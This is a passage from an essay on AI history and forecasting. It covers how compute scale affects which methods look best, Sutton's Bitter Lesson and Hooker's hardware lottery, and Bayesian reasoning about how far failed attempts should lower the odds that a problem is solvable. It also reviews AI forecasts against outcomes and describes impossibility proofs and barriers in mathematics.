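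An invented example shows how this can mislead a researcher. Method A has an error of 100 on a small computer, and the error falls by 10% with every tenfold increase in compute. Method B starts at 110, but its error falls by 15% each time. With ten times the compute, A still has the lower error, at 90 compared with 93.5 for B. With a hundred times, B is slightly better, and with a million times, its error is about 41 compared with 53 for A. A researcher who can test the methods only up to ten times the compute will choose A, even though B is better with more. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point about real research and suggest that some methods might even perform worse on small machines and better on large ones.

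All of this happened far above the scale of the 1970s. By their estimate, a decade of better algorithms was worth only about a factor of 20 to someone training a network with 10^16 operations, less than the improvement in chips. At a million operations a second, a PDP-10 would have needed more than 300 years for that one small run. If the transformer's advantage keeps shrinking at smaller scales, then in the few days or weeks that a laboratory could have spared, the transformer might have had hardly any advantage at all. (ATTN/11 showed that a transformer could learn on such a machine, which is a different question from whether it would have beaten the alternatives.)

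The exact figures are not very reliable. Epoch AI objected that an earlier version of the study extrapolated savings to a scale about 100,000 times larger than its own experiments. Gundlach and colleagues also admit that more careful tuning might have improved their LSTMs. But the advantage did grow within the range they tested.

Scale-dependent methods also make it hard to give algorithms a fixed share of the credit. If a company keeps one transformer design and trains it with more compute every year, its algorithmic efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, although nobody has invented anything new. There is no growth relative to a slightly simpler transformer. Some of the algorithmic progress reported in studies of language models is therefore due to one invention, the transformer, which became more valuable as companies bought more computers.

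*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for why the important methods favour large machines. Researchers may have looked for methods that use more compute because they expected to have more every year. If they had expected to stay with small machines, they might have found methods that use those machines better. This is plausible, but AI researchers at 1 MIPS had every reason to look for methods suited to small machines for thirty years, and the symbolic programs they produced worked only on narrow subjects.

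### Can small experiments find good methods?

Small experiments can mislead even well-funded companies. In 2020 a group at OpenAI advised developers to use extra compute mainly to train larger networks. In 2022 a group at DeepMind found that network size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate, and that many existing models had been trained on too little text. Later researchers traced the disagreement to methods that mostly distort the results of experiments on small networks.

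Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small networks give good guidance if tuned thoroughly. Small networks are more sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. Among randomly chosen settings, 7.9% gave a nearly optimal result for a network with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% for one with 134 million. When the group tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, it found no regular relation between size and performance. The relation became clear with 64 combinations and accurate with 256.

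Lourie and colleagues tested their advice on the question of where in a transformer to place the steps that keep its signals in a stable range. The field had taken nearly three years to settle this. They reached the same answer with hundreds of small runs, using about as much computation as a handful of runs with a billion parameters. But one way of extending their curves to much larger networks gave the opposite answer, so they advise judging methods mainly within the tested range.

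So a good method can still show results on a weak computer, but finding the method takes many runs, which a weak computer is too slow to do. At the common ratio of 20 words of text per parameter, a PDP-10 would have taken about sixty years to train the 4-million-parameter network once. It could have trained much smaller networks in a reasonable time, but if those are even more sensitive, researchers with the slowest machines were also working with the networks most likely to fail for a trivial reason.

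### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Rich Sutton drew a general rule from this history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first but later holds them back. General methods that can use more computation eventually overtake these programs, and the two that seem to improve without limit are search and learning. His examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. As with methods A and B above, one method wins on small machines and is later overtaken, and here that method is hand-written knowledge.

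Sutton's rule fits the long run well, as speech recognition and Cyc show, but his examples simplify the history. Before the 1997 match, IBM's team worked mainly on Deep Blue's chess knowledge, and Harpy, which had the lowest published error rate in the speech competition of the 1970s, relied on a hand-written grammar. Designers of modern vision networks also build in some human knowledge, in the form of weight sharing.

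Sutton blames researchers for working as if computing power were constant, when "massively more computation inevitably becomes available" in slightly more time than a typical project takes. If Moravec's figures are right, AI researchers saw no such growth during their thirty years at 1 MIPS, so building knowledge into their programs was a sensible use of the computers they had. Sutton also writes that the eventual success came only after more computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use".

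People who cite *The Bitter Lesson* often forget the second condition. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (Beren, 2026) lists what developers needed to meet it for language models: a training goal that a network can't satisfy by a shortcut, text with endless detail to learn, a network that stays stable as it grows, a reliable way to adjust its weights, and systems for running thousands of chips. If one of these is missing, a larger network may stop improving or break down. Beren thinks this explains why the field didn't discover the benefits of scale immediately, even though making a network bigger is the easiest experiment to think of.

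### Albanie and the return of Moravec

Samuel Albanie, a researcher who evaluates AI systems, went further than Sutton in *Reflections on 2025* (December 2025). He calls his view the "Compute Theory of Everything" and finds it already complete in Moravec's 1976 essay. He relies most on a statement in Moravec's 1998 paper that AI tends to improve at the same pace as the hardware available to researchers. Albanie came to this view after he spent months designing specialised networks for computer vision and, in early 2021, a simple system trained with far more compute beat them.

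Moravec's rule has worked well for forecasting. Anyone who bet against it because of AI's record up to 1990 would have lost. The rule works best once somebody has a method that improves with compute, as was the case in vision by 2021.

Hardware is a much weaker explanation for the failures of the 1970s, because faster computers did not rescue Knuth's version of the 1960s solver or Cyc. Moravec's sentence would also be true if faster machines helped mainly by letting researchers find better methods.

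### Hooker's hardware lottery

Sutton and Albanie treat computing power as a single quantity. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that the kind of computer matters too. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available machines and software, "and not because the idea is superior to alternative research directions". Ideas that don't suit them may look like failures for decades.

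Neural networks are the main example in Sara Hooker's "The Hardware Lottery". They need enormous numbers of simple multiplications that a machine can do at the same time, while ordinary processors carry out instructions one after another and wait for data from memory. Graphics chips, designed for games and films, happened to suit the job. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another group did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips. Neither the principles of neural networks nor the general speed of computers had changed much in that year.

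Software also played a part. Until the mid-1990s, most AI students learned Lisp or Prolog, languages that made it easy to write logical rules but awkward to write neural networks. Hooker concludes that these languages contributed to the popularity of symbolic AI. If so, many of the failed programs were symbolic partly because that approach was convenient to try.

She overstates the case when she writes that training networks with several layers on ordinary processors "simply wasn't possible", since LeCun's 1989 digit reader is a counterexample. She concedes that it is hard to know whether a losing idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her theory is therefore more useful as a warning about ideas that nobody has tested fairly than as a defence of any one of them. One of her later examples is the capsule network, a design for vision that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors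 but very badly on graphics chips. It is still unclear whether it would work well at a large scale.

Hooker has since become a critic of scaling. Hooker (2024) asked whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, and a later essay argued that the link between compute and performance is uncertain and changing. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* repeats two of that essay's examples: Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B.

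These examples show that parameter count is a poor measure of a model, but they show less about compute. Llama-3 8B has about a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but used roughly a fifth of its training compute, because it learned from about 15 trillion pieces of text and Falcon from 3.5 trillion. Llama was also a newer model. This large gain in efficiency agrees with what Mertens and colleagues found for models below the frontier. It doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering for the best models, whose training compute has grown about fivefold a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

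Critics have a stronger case about diminishing returns. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that the famous graphs of 2020, which show a network's errors falling steadily as compute grows, use logarithmic scales on both axes and so hide how much compute each improvement takes. With the exponent of 0.063 used in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, halving the part of the error that training can remove takes about 60,000 times as much compute. A millionfold increase reduces it by a factor of only 2.4. But the error measures how well a model predicts the next word, and a modest improvement in that can be the difference between a model that writes broken sentences and one that writes working programs. The small reduction therefore need not be as discouraging as Lighthill's six extra steps of search.

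## How far should a failed attempt lower the odds that a problem is solvable?

The more likely an attempt would have been to succeed on a solvable problem, the more its failure suggests that the problem is unsolvable. Someone who casts a line once and catches nothing has learned very little about whether a pond has fish, but draining the pond would settle whether it had any.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence, puts numbers on this. It is easiest to use with odds, so a 30% probability that a problem is unsolvable becomes odds of 30 to 70:

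odds after the failure = odds before the failure × likelihood ratio.

A failed attempt multiplies the odds that a problem is unsolvable by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of failing if the problem is unsolvable divided by the chance of failing if it is solvable. The first chance is 100%, because every attempt at an unsolvable problem fails. If half of all attempts would fail even on a solvable problem, the ratio is 2 and the odds double. If 95% would fail, the ratio is about 1.05 and the odds hardly change.

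### A worked example

Suppose an unsolved problem that nobody understands well has a 30% chance of being unsolvable. Suppose also that the other 70% is spread evenly over the orders of magnitude of speed that a successful program might need, from 10^4 to 10^18 operations a second. A PDP-10 ran at about 10^6, and the largest supercomputers of the 2020s passed 10^18.

"Evenly" here means that every tenfold step gets the same share. There are 14 steps between 10^4 and 10^18, so each gets 5 percentage points. Spreading the 70% evenly over the speeds themselves would put nine-tenths of it between 10^17 and 10^18, which would be a strange belief about a problem one doesn't understand. The numbers are invented, but they show how the reasoning works.

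Suppose for now that researchers always succeed once their machine is fast enough. They try at 10^6 operations a second and fail. This rules out the two steps between 10^4 and 10^6, which held 10 points. What remains is 30 points for "unsolvable" and 60 for "needs a faster machine", so the probability that the problem is unsolvable is now

30 ÷ (30 + 60) = 33%.

Suppose a problem has a 30% chance of being unsolvable and a 70% chance of becoming solvable at one of fourteen steps in computing speed, with 5 percentage points on each step. A complete failure on the computers of the 1970s rules out two steps, which raises the probability that the problem is unsolvable to 30 ÷ (30 + 60), or about 33%. Failure at 10^16 operations per second, roughly the combined speed of ten of the best AI chips of 2023, rules out twelve steps and raises that probability to 30 ÷ (30 + 10), or 75%. The likelihood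 ratio in favor of the problem being unsolvable is about 1.17 for the failure on the slow machine and 7 for the failure on the fast one.

### Methods that nobody finds

Researchers can fail even when their machine is fast enough. A PDP-10 could have trained LeCun's digit reader, but nobody built that reader until 1989. If researchers find a method their machine could run only half the time, the failure at 10^6 removes only 5 of the 10 points, and the probability that the problem is unsolvable rises to 30 ÷ 95, or about 32%. At 10^16, the failure removes 30 points instead of 60, and the probability is 43% instead of 75%.

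A second group might try again at 10^6, with the same even chance of finding a method if one exists. If it fails too, the probability goes to 32.4%, and after a third failure to 32.9%. No number of failures at that speed raises it above 33%, because they can only rule out programs that would have run at that speed. The same limit applies to thirty years of AI research at 1 MIPS. Real attempts approach the limit more slowly, because most laboratories shared the same symbolic methods and so tended to miss the same things.

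The example also assumes that a machine fast enough to run the finished program is fast enough to develop it, but Moravec's experience with his vehicle suggests that development needs a faster machine. If developing a program takes ten times the speed of running it, a laboratory with 10^6 operations a second can only find programs that need 10^5 or less. That range covers one step instead of two, and the failure again raises the probability to about 32%. If development takes a hundred times the speed, the failure leaves the probability at 30%.

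### What drives the result

All of these cases follow from one formula. Let u be the starting probability that the problem is unsolvable, r the share of the solvable cases that the machine is fast enough for, and f the chance that researchers find a method when one is available. After a failure, the probability that the problem is unsolvable is

u ÷ (1 − (1 − u) × r × f).

In the example u is 0.3, r is 2/14 for the slow machine and 12/14 for the fast one, and f is 1 or 0.5. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

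| Assumptions | After failure at 10^6 | After failure at 10^16 |
|---|---|---|
| Original example, method always found | 33% | 75% |
| Method found half the time | 32% | 43% |
| Method found one time in ten | 30% | 32% |
| Starting at 10% unsolvable | 11% | 44% |
| Starting at 50% unsolvable | 54% | 88% |
| Required speed between 10^4 and 10^8 | 46% | 100% |
| Required speed between 10^10 and 10^18 | 30% | 63% |

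Failure on the slow machine leaves the starting probability almost unchanged. Whether someone in 1956 thought machine intelligence was probably possible or probably impossible, they had little reason to change their mind by 1976. Of the changes in the table, only a narrow range of required speeds makes the early failure lower the odds much. People who expected a modest computer to be enough should therefore have lowered their odds the most after the 1970s, while Moravec, who thought the machines were at least 100,000 times too slow for sight, had no reason to lower his.

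McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough, which makes a failed attempt stronger evidence that a problem is unsolvable. If the whole 70% lies below 10^6 and researchers always find the method when one exists, a single failure proves that the problem is unsolvable. McCarthy avoided that conclusion by holding that the field lacked ideas, which amounts to a low f. If researchers have a one in ten chance of finding the method, the failure raises his probability that the problem is unsolvable only from 30% to 32%.

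The value of f matters far more for the fast machine. Failing at 10^16 is strong evidence if the researchers were likely to find a solution if one existed, and almost none if they weren't.

### Hope during a fruitless search

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, studied a problem with the same structure. You are looking for a letter. There is an 80% chance that your assistant put it in one of your desk's eight drawers, each equally likely. You open some of the drawers, one by one, and don't find it. What is now the chance that it is in the desk at all, and what is the chance that it is in the next drawer?

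| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

With each empty drawer, the chance of finding the letter at all falls, while the chance that it is in the next drawer rises. A student at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem found an easy way to see why, which is to imagine that the desk has ten drawers, two of them locked, and that the letter is equally likely to be in any of the ten. After four empty drawers, six are left, of which four will open. The chance of finding the letter has fallen from 8 in 10 to 4 in 6, and the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 1 in 10 to 1 in 6.

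The same trick works for the example. The 14 tenfold steps are 14 drawers worth 5 percentage points each, and the 30% for "unsolvable" is six locked drawers. After the failure at 10^6, six of the 18 remaining drawers are locked, which is 33%. After the failure at 10^16, six of the remaining eight are locked, which is 75%. The chance that the next tenfold increase in speed brings success rises from 1 in 20 at the start to 1 in 18 and then to 1 in 8. A researcher who has failed on every machine up to 10^16 is therefore right both to doubt that the problem is solvable and to be more excited about the next machine than about any before it.

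People find this very hard. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students in Massachusetts problems of this kind, some about the desk and some about waiting for a late bus. Only 12 saw that the overall chance falls while the next-step chance rises, and none worked out a correct set of numbers. When the researchers drew the two locked drawers for a second group, a third of the answers were right. But none of these students could then solve the bus problem, which is the same problem with five-minute intervals instead of drawers.

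Most of the wrong answers came from two mistakes, and both turn up in arguments about AI. Some students kept the overall chance fixed. One wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" An enthusiast who says that old failures prove nothing is making the same mistake, although it is a small one if the machine was slow enough. Other students kept the chance for each drawer fixed at 10% and subtracted it every time they opened one. After seven empty drawers, they put the chance of finding the letter at 10%, when it should have been 33%. In the example, the same subtraction would leave a 10% chance that the problem is solvable after the failure at 10^16, instead of the correct 25%.

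It can make sense to keep searching even as hope of success falls. Benkert and Letina (2024), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, model a researcher who chooses in each period which of several projects to pay for, when at most one of them can succeed. They prove that if the search is worth starting, the best policy is to continue until it succeeds, even though it may never do so. Researchers who keep going after decades of failure may therefore be acting reasonably, and their persistence is poor evidence that the problem is solvable.

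### What counts as a failure?

The example counts failures by the speed of the machine. Most people count years instead, as in "they have been trying since 1956". The usual formula for this is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to whether the sun will rise tomorrow. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising each day and that, before the first day, every value of this chance was equally likely, so after N sunrises in N days, the chance of another is (N + 1) ÷ (N + 2).

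*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person. By 2020, researchers had failed to build AGI for 64 years, counting from the Dartmouth meeting, so the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036.

Davidson thinks this is far too high, because the rule also gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, which are unrealistic starting odds for ambitious research. The results also depend on an arbitrary choice of how long each attempt lasts. The ten-year figure falls to 83% if an attempt lasts two years instead of one, and rises to 99% if it lasts a month.

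His remedy is to choose the chance of success in the first year from experience with other ambitious technologies. If that chance is 1 in N, then after n years of failure the chance for the next year is

1 ÷ (N + n).

Laplace's rule is the special case where N is 2. Davidson prefers an N of 300, with a range from 100 to 1,000. With N at 300, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, and the probability of AGI by 2036 is 4%. Anyone who thought at the start that a problem would take centuries should not be much discouraged by a few decades of failure. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. A forecaster whose estimate is much below 5% on these grounds must have believed before the research began that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

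Years also don't all deserve the same weight. The Romans did not build an AI, but hardly anybody would count that as a failed attempt. When Davidson started the count in 5000 BC and gave less weight to years with fewer people or slower technological progress, the almost seven thousand years were equivalent to between 139 and 220 modern ones.

He also tried counting each 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI, instead of counting calendar years. This raised his central estimate for 2036 to 8%, because the field was growing unusually fast. Another version counts each 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system. He used percentages because nobody knows even roughly how much compute is enough, and the worked example uses tenfold steps for the same reason. One tenfold step contains about 231 of these 1% increases.

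By this last count, AI research had hardly any failures in the thirty years when its computers ran at 1 MIPS, if Moravec's figures are right. It has had a great many since 2010, along with many successes.

Davidson's central estimate with this count was 15%, which depends partly on when the counting starts. In one version, he assumed that AGI was impossible before anyone could afford to run a program with the computing power of a human brain for two weeks, which he put at 10^21 operations. This is the strictest form of the hardware explanation, since no failure before that point counts. It gives AGI an even chance of arriving by the time compute reaches 10^41 operations, his colleague's estimate for repeating all of evolution. Another version starts counting in 1956 and gives an even chance by 10^24 operations, the number a brain performs in thirty years.

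The 10^24 version gives a 12% chance of success by 2036, and the version that ends at evolution gives about 17%, even though the first needs far less compute. Under the 10^24 version, success was already close to expected by 2020, when the largest training run used about 3 × 10^23 operations, so the lack of success by then lowers its estimate. The other version gave success little chance at that level of compute, so the same failure lowers its estimate much less.

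Davidson also considered a model very like the worked example. It spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the 20 tenfold steps between 10^21 and 10^41 operations and keeps 20% for anything beyond them. As with the drawers, each failure raises the chance that the next step succeeds. In his other models each failure lowers that chance, because the search has no last step. Assuming a last step makes sense where something like the brain suggests how much computing is enough, but much less sense for a problem that nothing in nature has solved.

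His final average over all the models was 8% by 2036. He deliberately left out everything people knew about how good AI systems already were, so he didn't intend it as a complete forecast. Progress since then has made it look very low. His cautious assumption that the largest training run would cost 100 million dollars by 2036 was out of date by 2024.

### Should we discount forecasts because earlier ones failed?

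A separate argument based on the failures of the 1970s is that the founders of AI were far too optimistic, so perhaps we should assume that today's hopeful AI forecasters are too.

Someone making this argument can easily count the same evidence twice. Simon's forecast of a computer chess champion by 1967 failed because nobody had built one by then. Someone who has already become more pessimistic because of that failure shouldn't become more pessimistic again because Simon had predicted success. The missed date is a reason to trust Simon's forecasts less, but distrusting a forecaster is a reason to ignore the forecast and go back to what one believed before hearing it. It would be a reason to believe the opposite only if the forecaster did worse than chance. If people are equally likely to announce that success is twenty years away whether or not it is, the likelihood ratio is 1 and their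 announcements should not change anyone's estimate.

The best-known evidence about the forecasters is a collection of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, which Armstrong and Sotala analysed in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). Of the 55 predictors whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 named a date within five years of their expected death, which contradicts the popular joke that experts always predict AI just in time to save their own lives. The predictions fit better with another joke, that AI is always about twenty years away. About a third gave a date 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed a similar pattern.

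Because of a mistake, Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everybody else's, a finding people still repeat. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not identify who was an expert. The column Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on some other kind of argument, so Moravec, Good and three others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, confirmed the mistake and pointed out that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

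When the groups are sorted correctly, 54% of people working on general AI predicted it within 10 to 25 years, compared with 27% of other AI researchers. Only 8% of the first group put it more than 75 years away, compared with 23% of the others. The groups are small, but the results suggest that the people who publish the most hopeful dates are not typical of the field.

Muehlhauser also doubted that the collection was representative. He sorted 65 forecasts from a later version and found that 46 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and a series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. The people who searched for the forecasts worked for an institute with ties to those futurists. They found only three forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two of them Moravec's, and all three extrapolated the growth of computer power. A different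 search might have found quite different predictions, so he advised against drawing strong conclusions from the pattern in these forecasts.

Selection also affects published forecasts in general. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, cites Grace's worry that optimists are more likely to go into AI and that early dates are more likely to be published. He also noticed that the median forecast had moved about one year later each year. He suspects that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems rash and anything later seems overconfident.

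Even a sensible forecaster's predicted date for AGI would slip. If AGI has the same known chance of arriving every year, the expected wait never gets shorter, so the date moves back a year for each year without success. Under Davidson's formula, where each failure also lowers the yearly chance, the median date moves back two years for each such year. Both the habit Muehlhauser describes and ordinary learning from failure would explain the slipping date.

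Modern forecasters know this history too, which is another reason not to discount their forecasts automatically. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel where senior AI researchers warned their colleagues, in the middle of a boom, not to repeat the promises of the 1960s. If forecasters have already lowered their estimates because of those promises, a reader who lowers them again will be too pessimistic.

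### Forecasts that were too slow

Recent forecasts suggest that some people did overcorrect. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt organised a forecasting contest about MATH, a set of school competition problems. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters expected the best program to solve 12.7% of them by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% was extremely unlikely. The best program solved about half. Forecasters underestimated progress again in the next contest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters, the people with the best general forecasting records, missed by the most.

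A larger tournament in 2022 had a similar result. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate and other fields. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. The same people were too optimistic about green technology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, so they did not underestimate AI because they were pessimistic about technology in general. They expected machines to remove at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the true figure was 0.01 million.

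Other forecasts have been about right. In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would manage 32 specific tasks, such as transcribing speech as well as a person. Levermore (2023) estimated that they had expected AI to manage about nine of these by early 2023, and judged that it had managed ten. He also tested whether correcting for AI researchers' supposed optimism would have improved the forecasts. He used the Brier score, a measure of error that is 0 for perfect forecasts and 0.25 for always answering 50%. The researchers scored 0.21. Lengthening all their predicted waiting times by half would have worsened the score to 0.27, and shortening them by a similar factor would have worsened it to 0.29. Their long-range forecasts have been less accurate. They gave a median of 50 years for proving theorems worthy of the best mathematics journals, and AI was proving such theorems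 within ten.

Forecasts of AI progress in 2025 erred in both directions. In one survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. On Cybench, which tests computer security skills, the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Progress was slower than many people expected on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. A contributor to the blog Planned Obsolescence was somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about how much money AI companies would make.

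Forecasting test scores a year ahead is much easier than forecasting human-level AI decades ahead, and skill at one may not carry over to the other. In the 2022 tournament, the people with the most accurate short-term forecasts did not lean toward any particular view of the long-term risks. Nobody has a track record on AGI itself, but the existing record is evidence for wide margins of error in both directions. It does not support discounting optimistic forecasts by a standard amount.

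### Can "the machines were too small" excuse any failure?

The worked example may seem to allow endless excuses. If a failure at 10^6 operations a second lowers the odds by only three points, an enthusiast can blame the computer, wait for a better one, fail again and blame that one too.

This works only for someone who keeps raising the speed required. The range in the example stops at 10^18, and each tenfold step without success removes 5 of the 70 points, so none are left by 10^18 if researchers always find an available method. Suppose the enthusiast reacts to the failure at 10^16 by deciding that the range should have gone up to 10^30. Had it done so from the start, each step would have held only 2.7 points, and the failure would have raised "unsolvable" to 44% instead of 75%. But if somebody had solved the problem with a program that needed between 10^8 and 10^9 operations a second, the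 person with the narrow range would have given that result nearly twice the probability, and would deserve more trust afterwards. An enthusiast who widens the range only after the failure wants the smaller rise in "unsolvable" without having accepted a lower probability for an earlier success.

It therefore matters whether people name the required speed in advance, as Moravec did in 1998 with his 100 trillion operations a second. If computers that fast had still been unable to recognise a cup or hold a conversation, that would have been strong evidence against his explanation. Programs could do both by the early 2020s. This counts in his favour, though not overwhelmingly, because people who thought AI mainly lacked good methods also expected it to succeed eventually.

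Armstrong and Sotala recommend turning vague claims about AI into predictions that events could contradict. The claim that a program failed because the machines were too small then becomes a prediction that the same program, or a close variant, will work on a bigger machine. That prediction held for chess programs but not for Cyc or the satisfiability method of the 1960s, so small machines can no longer explain why those two failed.

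Armstrong and Sotala also object to forecasts such as "computers will soon match the brain, so AI will arrive soon", because these assume that no new ideas are needed. The example supports their objection, since after a failure at 10^6, the next tenfold increase in speed has a 5.6% chance of bringing success if researchers always find an available method, and a smaller chance if they don't. Even if slow machines explain past failures well, faster ones may not reliably bring success.

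Certainty makes a belief immune to failure. Falk and colleagues mention a story in which Sherlock Holmes deduces that one of six plaster busts of Napoleon contains a pearl. Because he has no doubt, each worthless bust makes him more confident that the next one holds the pearl, and the formula gives the same result when the starting probability is 100%. No failure, on any machine, can change the mind of an enthusiast who starts out certain that a problem is solvable.

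The excuse that nobody has had the right idea yet is much harder to test than the one about small machines. If researchers find an available method only one time in ten, even a failure at 10^16 raises the probability that the problem is unsolvable only from 30% to 32%, and faster machines won't change that much. Nobody can directly measure the chance of finding a method that may not exist, so the best substitute is how often researchers overlooked methods within reach. Backpropagation and the simplest form of statistical translation suggest that this happened quite often in the 1970s. But a list of such cases can include only methods that somebody eventually found, so it provides no evidence about problems that no method can solve.

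## What would show that an unsolved problem cannot be solved?

When nobody knows how good the searchers were, a failed search is weak evidence that a problem cannot be solved. Mathematicians can sometimes give stronger evidence by proving that no solution of a certain kind exists. Such a proof holds no matter how clever later researchers are or how fast their machines are, but it applies only to the exact task it describes.

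### Impossibility proofs

Programmers would like a checker that takes any program and any input and always answers correctly whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved, in effect, that nobody can write one. In its modern form the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose somebody has written the checker.
2. Use it to write another program, called Contrary. Given the text of a program, Contrary asks the checker whether that program stops when its input is its own text. If the answer is yes, Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.
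3. Now give Contrary its own text. If the checker answers that Contrary stops, it loops. If the checker answers that it loops, it stops.
4. The checker is wrong about Contrary either way, so it does not do what we supposed.

This rules out a checker that has to be right about every program, but not one that sometimes answers "don't know" or only has to deal with the programs people actually write. In 2006 researchers at Microsoft described a tool that could often prove that the code controlling printers and disks would not get stuck in a loop. In 2024 a largely amateur online group finished determining whether each of the roughly 17 trillion machines of one small type stops when started on a blank tape. The slowest one that stops takes 47,176,870 steps.

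Turing's proof also assumes unlimited memory. A program confined to a PDP-10's 9.4 million bits of main memory must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and loop for ever. A checker could therefore wait to see which happens. But the number of possible states is 2 to the power of 9.4 million, so the wait could be far too long for this exception to be of practical use.

Another kind of impossibility proof shows that no one can settle a question from a given set of assumptions. In 1878 Georg Cantor conjectured that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Kurt Gödel proved in 1940 that no one can disprove this from the usual axioms of mathematics, and Paul Cohen proved in 1963 that no one can prove it from them either (assuming that the axioms don't contradict each other). Someone who accepts further axioms might still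 settle it.

Nobody in the 1970s had a proof that the goals of AI were impossible to reach. Minsky and Papert's theorems came closest, but they applied only to networks with a single adjustable layer.

### Barriers to a method

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a family of methods will not answer a question, even when they can't prove that the question has no answer. The best-known examples concern P versus NP, the open question of whether NP-complete problems can be solved quickly. If they can, so can every problem whose answers are quick to check.

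In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay explained why one natural approach to P versus NP was failing. They considered programs that can consult an oracle, an outside source that answers questions of some fixed type in a single step. Turing's argument still works for these programs, because Contrary uses only the checker's answers, whatever else the programs can consult. Many other arguments about computation also work with any oracle. But the three described one oracle that makes everything quick to check also quick to solve, and another that does not. The second kind of oracle can hide a password. Checking a guess takes one question, but finding a password of 100 binary digits may take 2^100 questions. An argument that works with every oracle would have to lead to the same conclusion in both cases, so it can't settle P versus NP.

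Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found a different barrier in 1994. Researchers had proved that certain tasks need large circuits by finding an easily tested property that most tasks have but no task with a small circuit has. Razborov and Rudich noticed that a test for such a property could also distinguish random data from the imitation randomness used in encryption. If strong encryption is possible, as almost everyone believes, then no test of this kind can prove that NP-complete problems need large circuits, because encryption relies on the same sort of difficulty that the proof is supposed to establish.

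People sometimes get around barriers. By 1990 several researchers had proved an important theorem about interactive proofs by turning logical formulas into polynomials, even though the theorem is false with some oracles. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson proved that this method won't settle P versus NP either. Barriers are a good reason to abandon particular methods, and they often show what a successful method would need, but they are little evidence that the question has no answer.

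A barrier can also suggest that people are trying to prove something false. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians spent decades trying to prove that a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. In *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation*, Terence Tao (2014) altered the equations while keeping the conservation of energy and nearly all the general estimates that people had used. He then proved that the altered flow can stop being smooth after a finite time ("blow up"). A proof that relied only on those general features therefore cannot work, because it would also apply to the altered equations, where its conclusion is false. Tao wrote that he was "increasingly inclined to believe" that the real equations blow up as well.

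In September 2026, mathematicians at OpenAI directing 10,000 AI agents found a blowup in the Navier–Stokes equations, as Quanta Magazine reported in *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The barrier had correctly shown that the old methods could not prove that the flow always stays smooth, but no better method could have proved it either, because the claim is false.

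### Existence proofs

One working example refutes the claim that something is impossible. Birds showed that heavy things can fly, as Moravec emphasised, and brains show that seeing and understanding speech are possible. A human brain does both on about 20 watts, so the difficulty that programs of the 1970s had with these tasks did not come from a law of physics.

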